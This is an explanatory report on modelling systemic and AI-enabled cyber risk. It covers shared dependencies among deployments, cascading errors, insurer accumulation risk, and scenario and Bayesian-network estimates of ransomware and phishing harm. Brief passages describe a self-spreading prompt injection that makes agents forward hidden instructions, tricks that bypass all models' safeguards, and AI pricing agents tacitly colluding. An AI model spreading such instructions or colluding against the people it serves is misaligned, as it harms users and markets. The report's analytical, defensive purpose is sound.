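| Bank: decides on overdrafts | Vendor 2 | M, fixed version | South | Its own | Public agency | Decisions wait |
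| Public agency: assesses disability claims | Vendor 3 | M, newest version | North | L | Hospital A | Staff assess a tenth of them |
| Hospital B: sorts referrals by urgency | Vendor 4 | N | North | L | Hospital A, software supplier | Nurses sort them in office hours |
| Software supplier: writes program updates | Bought directly from the provider | N | South | L | – | Programmers write them |
| Grid operator: schedules repairs | Built in-house | K | Own servers | Its own | Software supplier | Engineers schedule them |

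Vendors 1, 2 and 3 all use model M. To find this connection, the analyst has to ask what the products run on, because the contracts show only that each organisation uses a different vendor.

The analyst can count such overlaps. Let d(i, c) be 1 if deployment i needs component c, and 0 otherwise. Then the number of deployments that need a component is:

n(c) = Σᵢ d(i, c)

This gives n(M) = 3, n(N) = 2, n(North) = 3, n(South) = 2 and n(L) = 4. The login service is the most widely shared component, and an inventory of AI models alone would have left it out.

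A similar sum gives the number of components that two deployments share:

s(i, j) = Σ_c d(i, c) × d(j, c)

Hospital A and the public agency share three components (M, North and L), while Hospital A and the bank share only M. These counts help the analyst decide where to look first, but they aren't probabilities of joint failure.

Which deployments are affected also depends on the kind of fault. An outage of M would stop all three deployments that use it. A bad update to M would reach Hospital A and the agency but not the bank, which stays on a fixed version. If the provider retired that old version, only the bank would have to change.

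Suppose a bad update makes M ignore the last page of long documents. Hospital A's summaries begin to leave out patients' lasting disabilities. The agency's own assistant also skips pages, and the hospital summaries it reads are already incomplete, so the agency refuses claims it should have granted. The bank counts benefit payments as income, so it turns down some of the same people for overdrafts. Hospital B uses model N, but it relies on Hospital A's summaries, so it gives some patients too low a priority.

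Hospital B's priority ratings also go back into the patients' records, which Hospital A's assistant reads before it writes the next summary. The original mistake can therefore return to Hospital A and look like independent confirmation. An update that only two deployments installed has now affected four, and nobody has called in the human fallback because no system has stopped running. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) notes more generally that errors are hard to detect and attribute when one agent's output becomes another's input.

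The arrows from the software supplier lead, directly or indirectly, to all five other deployments. The supplier sends updates to the grid operator and Hospital B, and Hospital B's ratings lead on to Hospital A, the agency and the bank. An error could follow these routes but might not. For example, a nurse who reads the referral letter herself could stop it at Hospital B.

The analyst should trace backups in the same way. If Vendor 1 keeps a spare connection to model N, Hospital A can keep working through an outage of M. But if the spare connection also runs in the North region and uses login service L, a failure of either will still stop the hospital's work. And if many vendors use N as their backup, an outage of M will send all their traffic to N at once.

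### Sources of joint failure that an inventory can miss

Insurers have a direct interest in such maps because a shared fault can bring them hundreds of claims in the same week. They call this accumulation risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) sorts the sources of this risk into three classes. The paper's co-authors include staff of insurers, AI companies and universities.

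| Source | Class | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A few cloud companies | Single point of failure | An outage across a whole region |
| A few model providers | Single point of failure | A flawed update, or the withdrawal of a model |
| Widely used applications and tools | Single point of failure | A flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce that could expose customer data |
| Changes in the law | Correlation | A court ruling that makes every deployer liable for more |
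| Weaknesses common to the technology | Correlation | A trick that gets past the safeguards of all models |
| Interaction between agents | Systemic | Agents at different firms react to one another in a loop |

The first class is the easiest to find with an inventory. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) provide roughly 60 per cent of the cloud services that AI agents run on, and three (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) account for more than 80 per cent of the market for models. They add that nobody systematically tracks what share of deployed agents relies on those three model providers, so the market figure is only a rough guide to how many agents would fail together.

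A provider can also cause problems without an outage. In 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more flattering and agreeable, then reversed the change a week later after many users complained. The service stayed up throughout, so an organisation that monitored only whether its assistant was responding would not have detected the change.

A change in the law can affect several deployments at once even if no component fails. If an appeals court ruled that organisations must pay compensation for errors in AI-written medical or financial assessments, Hospital A, the agency and the bank would all face new claims on the same day. Trout and colleagues point out that unexpected shifts in legal doctrine helped bring liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s. An analyst could account for this risk by recording which country's law applies to each deployment and who is liable for its mistakes.

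Model retirements are also easy to overlook because providers plan them. Many businesses then have to move to a successor at about the same time, and each may find that the new model makes different mistakes. New capabilities can also affect many organisations at once. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Such a model changes the risk even for organisations that don't use it, because they all run software it could attack.

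Trout and colleagues classify weaknesses common to the technology as correlation, but one of their examples, the self-spreading prompt injection, fits the third class at least as well. This is a hidden instruction that makes an AI agent pass the same instruction on to other agents. It can spread only if many agents share a weakness and there is a route between them, so the analyst would have to look at both the plain lines and the arrows to see how far it could travel.

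### Does rapid patching limit the damage?

So far researchers have only demonstrated attacks on such shared weaknesses, and none has lasted or caused a major loss. Trout and colleagues think the speed of AI development is part of the reason. Companies rebuild large parts of the technology every few months, so a hidden flaw has less time to cause losses than a toxic product that harms people for decades before anyone sues.

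This argument is strongest for a flaw that a provider can fix in one place, and weaker for consequences that outlast the flaw. In the example above, the provider could correct M within a day, but the wrongly refused claims would stay refused until somebody reopened them. The bank uses a fixed version of M, which might not get the correction at all.

Patching can also cause the kind of joint failure it is meant to prevent. In 2024, a faulty update to cybersecurity software disabled about 8.5 million devices worldwide. The outage did not involve AI, but Zurich and St. Gallen cite it as an example of shared technology dependencies. Organisations in unrelated industries discovered that they relied on the same security product. The six-deployment table would not have shown this dependency because it has no column for security software. After such an outage, an analyst should add a column for the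 failed component and fill it in for every deployment.

Frequent patching therefore fixes each flaw sooner but creates more chances for a bad update to reach everyone. Whether it lowers total risk depends on how carefully providers test updates and whether they release them to a few customers first.

Outages that happen close together can also appear connected when they aren't. Suppose an email service, a bank and an airline all fail in the same week. The airline traces its outage to a hurried patch for a flaw that an AI model had found, but the causes of the other two are still unknown. The timing alone doesn't show that the same rush to patch caused all three.

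But the patch explains only the airline's outage. There are thousands of large organisations, so several will sometimes have system failures in the same week by chance. An analyst should add a line to the graph only after finding the component the failed systems shared or the channel between them.

### Different models with the same faults

The graph also cannot show similarities between components that it lists separately. Zurich and St. Gallen distinguish two ways AI losses can spread. *Concentration* means that many organisations depend on the same provider, model or infrastructure, as with model M. *Correlation* means that separate systems make similar mistakes because they have similar data, architecture or decision rules. Trout and colleagues use "correlation" more broadly in their classification, where it also covers outside events such as a court ruling.

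For example, models M and N might both have learned from medical articles that recommend an outdated dose. Hospitals A and B would then make the same mistake, although they use different vendors and models. Neither provider would have an outage to report. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) concludes that counting suppliers is a poor way to judge how well an organisation has spread its risk.

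Trout and colleagues write that most application developers keep a second model provider as a backup. This helps when the first provider goes down, but much less if both models give the same wrong answer.

An analyst can look for correlated failures by giving models M and N the same test cases and comparing their mistakes. If they fail on the same cases much more often than they would by chance, the analyst should add a node to the graph for the shared weakness and connect it to every deployment that uses either model. The test cases must resemble the work the models are deployed to do, because two models may make the same mistakes about drug doses but different ones about contracts.

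Zurich and St. Gallen also sort risks into four zones, according to how well people understand them and how widely the losses could spread:

1. limited losses with an understandable cause
2. losses with an identifiable cause that can affect many companies at once
3. errors that are hard to understand, where it is unclear who is liable or how the system reached its decision
4. systemic risks whose causes and scale almost nobody can determine in advance

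A failure of login service L would belong in the second zone. The refused disability claims might start in the third zone and move to the second once someone traced them to the update. The zones help an organisation decide which risks need more investigation, but Netzwoche's *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken* (2026) notes that they don't include probabilities of failure.

The report is based on 50 interviews held between July and September 2026, 36 with Zurich executives and 14 with outside specialists. Interviews are a reasonable way to collect possible weaknesses, but they cannot establish how common those weaknesses are, and the report doesn't measure the frequency or cost of systemic AI failures. Most of the interviewees work for the same insurer, so they may worry about and overlook the same things.

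Hacker and colleagues divide AI systemic risk in a similar way but add the setting in which people use the model. They distinguish four levels:

- **Single model:** many organisations adopt one model, and its errors appear in all of them.
- **Multiple models:** different models fail in similar or connected ways, for example because developers trained them on similar data.
- **Model and platform:** a company builds AI into a large online platform, where feedback or sheer reach spreads the harm. They cite Grok, which produced non-consensual intimate images at scale on X.
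- **Model and institution:** a government body, court or bank builds AI into important decisions. A predictive policing system, for example, can send officers to the same districts year after year because past records point there.

One deployment can belong to several levels. The public agency in the example shares model M with two other organisations and also makes decisions that people depend on for their income. An analyst who recorded only the shared model would know how far a fault could spread, but could miss how severely it would harm those people.

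### Harm from interaction

The last two levels both involve feedback, which is hard to identify from a list of components. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) explores feedback through two invented scenarios, one about electricity and one about welfare benefits.

In the electricity scenario, AI agents trade power for households, for companies that pool the output of many households, and for larger firms. An optimistic forecast leads several agents to buy, which raises the price slightly. Agents that follow price trends then buy too. Trade news services report the rise, which gives agents that read the news another reason to buy. The price keeps rising above the real cost of generating power until an event such as the sudden loss of a power station bursts the bubble.

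The agents in this story affect one another through the price, even though none of them is faulty and they need not share a model or exchange messages. An inventory that recorded only direct transfers of data would not show this connection, so the analyst should also list the markets, queues and public records that deployments both read and change.

The same scenario includes a case that combines sharing and interaction. Competing electricity traders may all use one vendor's pricing software, and their programs may push prices up together without any agreement between the traders' managers, like the two shops' agents described earlier. Darius and colleagues compare this to the US case against RealPage, whose software allegedly helped landlords align their rents.

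The welfare scenario starts with one agency's AI system wrongly labelling a citizen as high-risk. The label passes to other agencies, whose systems use similar data and tend to produce the same result. Officials take the matching results as confirmation. The citizen then faces more checks and delays, and may stop applying for help. The systems may then treat fewer applications as evidence of lower need for support. Eventually many citizens lose trust in the state and withdraw from it. The loop between the two hospitals in the six-deployment example works the same way on a small scale.

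Darius and colleagues base this scenario partly on real scandals, including SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud that was used only in poor neighbourhoods. Those cases are good evidence that automated systems can treat people unfairly and destroy trust, but weaker evidence for the full chain of events, because the scenario assumes future networks of AI agents that act for both agencies and citizens.

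From the scenarios and earlier research, Darius and colleagues compile 17 risks in seven groups:

- **Communication:** agents exchange too little information, communicate in ways nobody can follow, or overreact to changes in one another's behaviour.
- **Start-up:** an early mistake spreads and becomes permanent.
- **Limit:** the system settles into a harmful pattern over time, such as herding.
- **Exit:** agents stop trusting the system and leave it.
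- **Coalition-building:** some agents act together against the interests of others, as in tacit price-fixing.
- **Resource management:** agents overuse something they share, or distribute it unfairly.
- **Complexification:** simple problems combine into larger ones, or safe parts form an unsafe whole.

An analyst can use this as a checklist when following the arrows on a graph. At the loop between the two hospitals, the start-up group gives the analyst a reason to check whether an early wrong rating could ever disappear from a patient's record. Darius and colleagues don't claim the list is complete, and not every risk will apply in every field.

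They also offer a drawing notation called Agentology. Its structure diagrams use different symbols for predictable software, AI whose output varies, and people, and different lines for one-way information, two-way communication, and coordination through a shared environment such as a market. Its process diagrams show the order of events with solid arrows and feedback with dashed ones, and place system-wide patterns above the actions that produce them.

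Agentology could improve the six-deployment graph, which uses the same arrow for a message, a software update and a benefit payment. But Darius and colleagues acknowledge that it has rules for drawing a diagram (a syntax) but no exact meaning (semantics) from which a computer could work out what happens next. A dashed arrow shows that feedback exists, but not how strong or fast it is. To learn whether a disturbance would grow or die out, an analyst has to add numbers to the diagram and simulate the system.

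### Who has the data

No organisation holds all the records that a full map would need. Deployers know what they use their systems for and who can take over from them. Vendors know which models their products run on. Model providers can see which accounts send them requests, but often not which hospital or bank is behind a vendor's account. They may have no usage records for an open-weight model, which customers can run on their own servers. Cloud companies know who rents their machines, but not necessarily why.

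Trout and colleagues describe the same problem in incident data. AI developers and deployers have detailed logs of their own failures but can't see anyone else's. Academic databases cover more organisations but use only public reports, which leave out much of the detail. The EU's AI Act requires reports of some serious incidents, though much of that information will go only to regulators.

Insurers could combine the records of many customers, and some large brokers have started to. But insurers have often kept such data to themselves, hoping to set better prices than their competitors. Trout and colleagues argue that this advantage won't last in a field that changes so quickly, and want insurers to build a shared database. They expect companies to still hide near-misses that could damage their reputation unless governments require disclosure.

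Some secrecy is justified, because a public map of the components that hospitals and power grids share would help attackers choose targets. A regulator could collect the full records and publish only aggregate figures, such as the share of hospitals that depend on one model. Trout and colleagues list several measures of this kind that nobody tracks systematically, including how many agents rely on the same cloud companies, tools and data sources, and how much traffic passes between agents.

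### Signs of an incomplete map

The clearest sign of a gap in an entry is that the deployment stops when a component the entry doesn't mention fails. For example, if Hospital A's assistant stops when model N goes down, Vendor 1 has probably been sending part of its work to N. A large number of "unknown" entries suggests that the counts are too low. If the agency didn't know which model it used, for instance, n(M) would be 2 instead of 3.

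Gaps are harder to notice when systems keep running but give wrong answers. According to Netzwoche, similar weaknesses in separate systems may become apparent only when complaints, claims or lawsuits accumulate at different companies. If patients at both hospitals complained about the same wrong dose, the analyst would have a reason to compare M and N even though no line joins them, but only after the harm had happened.

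Maps also go out of date. A vendor can switch models overnight, and fast rebuilding limits how long an inventory stays accurate, just as it limits how long a flaw lasts. Each entry should therefore show when it was last checked, and contracts can require vendors to report a change of model or cloud region.

Organisations can also look for gaps before an accident happens. Zurich and St. Gallen recommend testing whether critical work can continue during a disruption, whether staff can override AI decisions, and whether they can switch to an alternative. Hospital A could block its connection to model M for an hour on a quiet morning, with doctors ready to write the summaries. If the appointment system also stops, the hospital has found a dependency missing from its records.

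## Turning a pathway into a calculation

To turn a pathway into a calculation, an analyst gives each step a number and decides how the numbers combine. For deliberate attacks, Murray and colleagues multiply four quantities:

annual risk = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × harm per success

The result is the expected harm per year, meaning the average over many years if conditions stayed the same. Murray and colleagues estimate the number of actors and the number of attempts separately because AI can change them for different reasons. It may lead people who lacked the skill for an attack to start trying it, and it may help criminals who already had the skill work faster. For an accident, an analyst would replace the first two quantities with the yearly number of triggering events, such as faulty updates.

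### Rules for combining steps

Most of the work goes into estimating the probability of success, because an attack usually has several steps. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack this way. It takes the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics.

When every step must succeed, the analyst multiplies their probabilities:

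P(all succeed) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p must be the probability that a step succeeds given that the earlier steps have succeeded. An intruder who has got past a company's email filter has probably found a company with weak security, so the next step will be easier there than at an average company. Using the success rate at an average company for that step would make the result too low.

When an attacker can try several routes and needs only one to work, the analyst calculates the chance that all of them fail and subtracts it from one:

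P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Adding the probabilities would double-count cases where two routes both work. The formula assumes the routes succeed or fail independently and covers only the routes on the analyst's list. Modellers normally add a small "leak" probability for unlisted routes. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity, which lowers their estimates.

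Sometimes choosing one route rules out another. In an example from Murray and colleagues, a thief can smuggle data out in disguised network traffic or have an insider carry it out on a USB stick, but trying both would risk exposure. If attackers choose the first route with probability q, then:

P(success) = q × p₁ + (1 − q) × p₂

### An invented ransomware attack

Suppose 50 criminal groups each attack four companies a year. In each attack, the group tries to break in with a deceptive email, which works 10 per cent of the time, and through a flaw in the company's software, which works 5 per cent of the time. If either works, the group then has to reach the main file server (a 50 per cent chance) and lock the files before anyone stops it (40 per cent). Each successful attack does $2 million of damage.

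P(break-in) = 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.145

P(success) = 0.145 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.029

Annual harm = 50 × 4 × 0.029 × $2 million = $11.6 million

The groups make 200 attempts a year, and on average 5.8 succeed. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.971²⁰⁰, or 99.7 per cent. The expected harm is the more useful figure for a crime this common, but the chance of at least one success may matter more for an attack that nobody has yet carried out.

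The choice of formula can matter as much as the numbers put into it. If each group had to choose one way in, and half chose email, the chance of a break-in would fall from 14.5 to 7.5 per cent and the annual harm to $6 million. An analyst therefore has to find out how criminals behave before choosing a formula.

Now suppose the groups start using an AI model. Their emails become more convincing, they find software flaws more often, and they demand slightly larger ransoms.

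| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 70 | 1.4 |
| Attempts per group per year | 4 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Break-in by email | 10% | 15% | 1.5 |
| Break-in through a software flaw | 5% | 8% | 1.6 |
| Break-in by either route | 14.5% | 21.8% | 1.5 |
| Reaching the file server | 50% | 55% | 1.1 |
| Locking the files | 40% | 40% | 1.0 |
| Whole attempt succeeds | 2.9% | 4.8% | 1.65 |
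| Harm per success | $2 million | $2.2 million | 1.1 |
| **Annual harm** | **$11.6 million** | **$44.3 million** | **3.8** |

No single input has more than doubled, yet the annual harm is almost four times as high because the increases multiply one another.

### Splitting the increase

The 3.8-fold rise is the product of three ratios: 2.1 for the number of attempts (1.4 × 1.5), 1.65 for their chance of success, and 1.1 for the harm per success. Murray and colleagues call the first "volume uplift" and the second "efficacy uplift".

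When the split is expressed in dollars, the parts don't add up to the total rise. If only the number of attempts had changed, annual harm would have risen by $12.8 million. The change in success alone would have added $7.6 million, and the change in harm per success $1.2 million. These sum to $21.5 million before rounding, but the actual rise is $32.7 million. The other $11.2 million arises only because the changes happened together.

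Logarithms solve this problem because they turn multiplication into addition:

ln 2.1 + ln 1.65 + ln 1.1 ≈ 0.74 + 0.50 + 0.10 = 1.34 ≈ ln 3.8

On this scale, volume accounts for about 55 per cent of the increase, success for 38 per cent and harm per success for 7 per cent. Murray and colleagues derive the same calculation from Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among its contributors.

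These percentages do not show what caused what. If attacks succeed more often, more criminals may take them up, so part of the rise in volume may result from the rise in success. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model this link.

None of the four quantities was consistently the main driver across Murray and colleagues' nine scenarios. In some, AI mostly increased the number of attackers, and in others it made attacks more likely to succeed or more damaging. The number of attempts per actor was never the largest contributor. The estimates date from late 2025, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

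### Replacing each number with a range

The estimate that 15 per cent of the deceptive emails would work is uncertain. An analyst can express this uncertainty by replacing each number with a probability distribution, a curve that gives more weight to more plausible values. Murray and colleagues ask experts for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies within that range. They then fit a curve to the answers.

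Probabilities are modelled with the Beta distribution, which only allows values between 0 and 1. If somebody starts with no opinion about a success rate and then sees 3 successes and 17 failures in 20 attempts, their belief about the rate is Beta(4, 18), where each number is one more than the corresponding count. The most plausible value is 3 in 20, or 15 per cent. After 200 attempts with 30 successes, it would still be 15 per cent, but the curve would be much narrower.

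Quantities such as the number of criminal groups have no natural upper limit, so for these Murray and colleagues use the PERT distribution. This is a Beta curve stretched between a lowest value *a* and a highest value *b*, with its peak at the best guess *m*. Its average is:

mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

The next table gives ranges for the attack with AI. The best guesses are the same as before.

| Input | Best guess | Distribution | Average |
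|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 70 | PERT, 40 to 130 | 75 |
| Attempts per group | 6 | PERT, 3 to 12 | 6.5 |
| Break-in by email | 15% | Beta(4, 18) | 18.2% |
| Break-in through a flaw | 8% | Beta(3, 24) | 11.1% |
| Reaching the file server | 55% | Beta(12, 10) | 54.5% |
| Locking the files | 40% | Beta(9, 13) | 40.9% |
| Harm per success | $2.2 million | PERT, $0.8 million to $8 million | $2.9 million |

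A computer combines the ranges by Monte Carlo simulation. It draws one value at random from each distribution and puts the values through the same formulas as before. One draw might give 62 groups, 8 attempts each, break-in rates of 21 and 6 per cent, later steps at 50 and 45 per cent, and $3 million per success, for an annual harm of $86 million. The computer repeats this thousands of times and sorts the results.

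With these inputs, about 30 per cent of the draws exceed $100 million, and 90 per cent fall between roughly $20 million and $220 million. A regulator with a $100 million limit could not have learned from the single figure of $44 million that the limit might be exceeded.

The average of the draws is $87 million, about twice the original answer, because a best guess is the most likely value, which can be lower than the average. Harm per success, for example, could plausibly be $5.8 million above its best guess but only $1.4 million below it, so its average is higher than its best guess. Several inputs are skewed the same way, and multiplying them compounds the difference. Murray and colleagues therefore warn against simply combining experts' best guesses.

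The shape of the ranges can make AI appear to reduce risk. In two of the nine scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies, Murray and colleagues estimated less harm with the AI of the time than without it. Language models stood in for human experts in these scenarios, and part of the explanation in their output was that AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers. But their ranges were also often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which lowers the average even when the best guess doesn't change. Comparing the best guesses directly shows whether they moved or only the ranges around them did.

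When several experts give estimates, the computer should also keep each expert's answers together. Suppose one expert puts the two steps of an attack at 10 and 20 per cent, and another puts them at 40 and 60 per cent. Their estimates for the whole attack are 2 and 24 per cent, which average 13 per cent. Averaging the experts' estimates at each step first would give 25 per cent times 40 per cent, or 10 per cent. Murray and colleagues therefore pick one expert at random for each draw and use that expert's distributions throughout.

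### What the range leaves out

The simulation above has one loop, and its randomness represents only uncertainty about the inputs. Each draw calculates the average annual harm for one set of inputs, rather than simulating an actual year in which some attacks happen to succeed and others fail. The 30 per cent is therefore the chance that the *expected* annual harm exceeds $100 million, not the chance that next year's harm will.

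If the analyst knew every input for the baseline attack exactly, the range would shrink to a single value, $11.6 million, and the simulation would show no chance of exceeding $100 million. Actual outcomes would still vary from year to year. Even if every attempt had the same 2.9 per cent chance of success, about 7 per cent of years would have two successes or fewer, and about 7 per cent would have ten or more.

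The harm done by each attack varies much more. An average of $2 million could mean that 99 attacks in 100 cost $1 million and one costs $101 million. In that case the damage would exceed $100 million in about 6 per cent of years, although the expected annual harm would still be $11.6 million. An insurer with $50 million in reserve would care far more about those years than about the average.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates total risk when a few very large losses account for much of the harm, and they recommend modelling such losses separately. They also mention a two-loop simulation as a remedy, which they left out to keep the first version simple. The outer loop draws the uncertain averages, as before. For each set of averages, the inner loop simulates many individual years, with a separate outcome for every attempt.

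The omission matters for legal thresholds. California's SB 53 counts damage above $1 billion in a single incident, and an estimate of average annual damage can't show how likely such an incident is. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer the probability that harm exceeds a given amount. To estimate that probability, an analyst needs a distribution for the cost of individual attacks, including the rare, extremely costly ones, which have the least data.

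### Networks that include defences

The ransomware calculation treats companies' defences as fixed and accounts for them implicitly, in figures such as the 40 per cent chance of locking the files. If companies responded to better deceptive emails by buying better email filters, the analyst would have to notice and change the figures by hand. Murray and colleagues list the lack of a detailed model of defenders' reactions as a limitation of their work.

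*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Bayesian network for judging when a risk becomes intolerable, with defences included as variables. Most of the thresholds that AI companies had published were yes-or-no tests of what a model can do, which the network would replace. These tests used undefined words such as "meaningful" and generally did not include probabilities.

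A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a few possible states. A variable with incoming arrows also has a table that gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of states of the variables that point to it. Jackson and colleagues sketch a network for phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal information or gain access. Its variables include the AI's command of language and the quality of email filtering, and its outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email.

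A small version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that AI can write emails as well as an expert fraudster, and a 70 per cent chance that a company's filter is strong. The table for the outcome might be:

| AI writes like an expert? | Filter | Chance that the employee opens the email |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Strong | 5% |
| Yes | Weak | 30% |
| No | Strong | 1% |
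| No | Weak | 10% |

To find the overall chance, the analyst weights each row by its probability:

P(opened) = 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.10 ≈ 0.09

An investigator can also use the same network to reason from an outcome back to its likely causes. If an employee has opened a malicious email, the chance that the filter was weak rises from 30 per cent to (0.054 + 0.012) / 0.0898, or about 73 per cent, so the investigator would have good reason to check the filter first.

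The analyst can also change one variable and recalculate. If new tests made it certain that AI writes as well as an expert, the chance that an email is opened would rise from 9 to 12.5 per cent. If every company had a strong filter, it would fall to 3.4 per cent. In this example, better filters would more than offset better fraudulent emails.

In a full network, the arrows would eventually lead to a variable for the threshold, with states such as "low", "medium", "high" and "intolerable". The network would output a probability for each state. A regulator might decide in advance to require an audit if the probability of "intolerable" passed 5 per cent. As Jackson and colleagues recognise, the network can't determine what society should find intolerable.

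Evidence on phishing supports modelling both attack and defence. In a 2024 study by Heiding and colleagues, people clicked on 54 per cent of AI-automated phishing emails, the same rate as for emails by human experts, compared with 12 per cent of ordinary ones. An analyst who modelled only the attack would see the risk rise 4.5-fold. But in the same study an AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, detected 97.25 per cent of phishing emails with no false alarms. If a filter that good screened 1,000 AI-written phishing emails, about 28 would get through and people would click on about 15, compared with 120 clicks on 1,000 ordinary phishing emails without a filter.

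This comparison favours the defence because it assumes that companies have installed the filter and that it works as well in daily use as it did in the study. Jackson and colleagues warn that many AI-based countermeasures are expensive to run and that attackers can fool them. A network can represent these doubts as further variables, such as the share of companies that can afford the filter.

### Why the networks remain small

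Each yes-or-no variable that an outcome depends on doubles the number of rows in its table, so two variables need four rows, as above, and ten need 1,024. Somebody has to supply a probability for every row, and there will be no data for most of them.

Arrows in a standard network also can't form a loop. Attackers change their emails to get past a new filter, and the filter's makers then update it, but the network can't have arrows both from attack to defence and back. An analyst can get around this by using separate variables for each month, which multiplies the number of variables again.

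Jackson and colleagues have so far built only small "toy" networks. They found plenty of information on phishing in reports from industry, government and universities, but no standard way to convert a model evaluation result into a probability. Their proposal is therefore less developed than the scenario method, which has at least produced estimates, for nine attacks, that others can dispute.

### Choosing between the two designs

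Both approaches use a Bayesian network. In Murray and colleagues' network, benchmark scores are at the top, and arrows lead from them to the steps of the attack. The difference is that they built theirs to calculate only the probability that the whole attack succeeds. They point out that it can't be used to answer other questions, such as how likely one step was to succeed given that another did.

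Jackson and colleagues argue for networks over Monte Carlo simulation partly because they think simulations typically need historical data to define the distributions. This is not a strong objection to Murray and colleagues' method, which fits the distributions to expert judgement. A network also needs expert judgement for its probability tables when data is missing. Analysts can also run a Monte Carlo simulation on a network, as Murray and colleagues do.

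The question the analyst has to answer is the better reason to choose one design over the other. Jackson and colleagues, who include members of both teams, later concluded in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that different governance questions may need different models. A model for deciding whether a risk has crossed a threshold should be clearest around that threshold. A model for choosing safeguards has to accurately represent how each safeguard interrupts the path to harm.

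The scenario method is better for estimating how much damage AI adds to a particular kind of attack, and at which step. In the ransomware example with AI, suppose a company could afford to halve either the success rate of break-ins through software flaws or the criminals' chance of locking the files. The first option would reduce expected harm only from $44 million to $37 million, because the criminals could still break in through email. The second would reduce it to $22 million, because the criminals have to lock the files however they break in.

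The threshold network is better suited to judging whether the overall situation has become unacceptable, especially when attack and defence are both changing. A provider about to release a model could enter its latest test results and new evidence on filters, then see how the probability of "intolerable" changes. The scenario method could produce a similar answer, but the analyst would first have to work out how the better filters affect each step.

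A threshold for all cyberattacks would require adding up many scenarios, which is hard because scenarios can overlap. One of Murray and colleagues' nine scenarios is about criminals who steal passwords and sell them, and its harm estimate had to include ransomware attacks by the buyers. Two other scenarios estimate the harm from ransomware directly, so an analyst who added all three could count some of the same attacks twice.

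## Getting the numbers from benchmarks, incidents and experts

The ransomware example used invented numbers. To assess a real model, an analyst can look for numbers in tests of AI systems, records of past events and expert judgement. Jackson and colleagues expect risk models to eventually combine all three sources, but there is no principled method yet for choosing among them or merging them.

### What tests, records and experts can support

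A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. A high score on a hacking benchmark is good evidence of what a model can do, but not of how many criminals will use it or how much damage they will do. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop also worried that models may recognise they are being tested, that developers may tune a model to the benchmark, and that companies publish results in formats that nobody can compare.

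An uplift study comes closer to what a risk model needs, because it compares how well one group does a task with AI and another does it without. Suppose 20 of 100 participants succeed alone and 35 of another 100 succeed with AI. The uplift is 15 percentage points, but with groups of that size the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 27 points. Such studies are also expensive, and their results apply only to the model the participants used. Murray and colleagues point out that some are impossible, since no researcher can recruit a leading state's hackers and have them attack a weapons manufacturer.

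Records of past events are the natural source for rates, such as the number of attacks per year, but they are incomplete. Attackers reveal little, victims often stay quiet to protect their reputation, and some attacks go unnoticed. Sources also differ in what they count. One source that Murray and colleagues consulted put ransomware attempts in 2022 at 493 million. If about 3,000 people carry out such attacks, each would have made more than 160,000 attempts that year, so the figure probably includes every deceptive email or automated scan.

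The records are even weaker on AI's contribution. According to Jackson and colleagues, public databases of software flaws typically don't record whether AI was involved, even when other sources confirm it. As criminals come to use AI routinely, new records will also no longer show what would have happened without it.

The historical record of a rare disaster can at best set an upper limit on its probability. Suppose a type of attack has not happened in 50 years. If its annual probability were *p*, the chance of 50 years without an attack would be (1 − p)⁵⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 6 per cent. This record is therefore fair evidence against an annual risk above 6 per cent. But it is little help in distinguishing a risk of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 10,000, and it covers a period before the AI in question existed.

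Experts can fill these gaps because they know things that no test or database contains, such as how criminal groups recruit. But without test results or incident reports to reason from, they can offer little more than a guess.

### Setting a baseline

The baseline is the risk without AI, or with AI too weak to make a difference. Murray and colleagues built theirs from historical rates, and their worked example is ransomware against companies with 75 to 250 employees. They first estimated how many criminal groups carry out this attack:

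- About 700 groups and individuals rent ransomware from its developers.
- About 200 of these are organised groups of roughly ten people.
- 40 per cent of those groups, or 80, go after companies of this size.
- 40 per cent of the 80, or 32, both steal the victim's data and lock it.
- 29 per cent of the 32, or about 10, break in through a flaw in software that faces the internet.

They put the plausible range at 1 to 40 groups. They calculated that a group of ten could attempt about 150 attacks a year, while historical data suggested about 350. They settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500.

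The chance that an attack succeeds came to 6.4 per cent. About 30 per cent of victims pay a ransom, which averages $550,000, so the expected ransom per successful attack is $165,000. Recovery costs another $650,000. The baseline is then:

10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Murray and colleagues checked this figure in two ways. First, it implies ransom income of about $210,000 a year per gang member before costs, which they found plausible. Second, if all 3,000 people in the trade earned that much, they would collect about $600 million a year, not far from the $813 million that the analysis firm Chainalysis reported for 2024.

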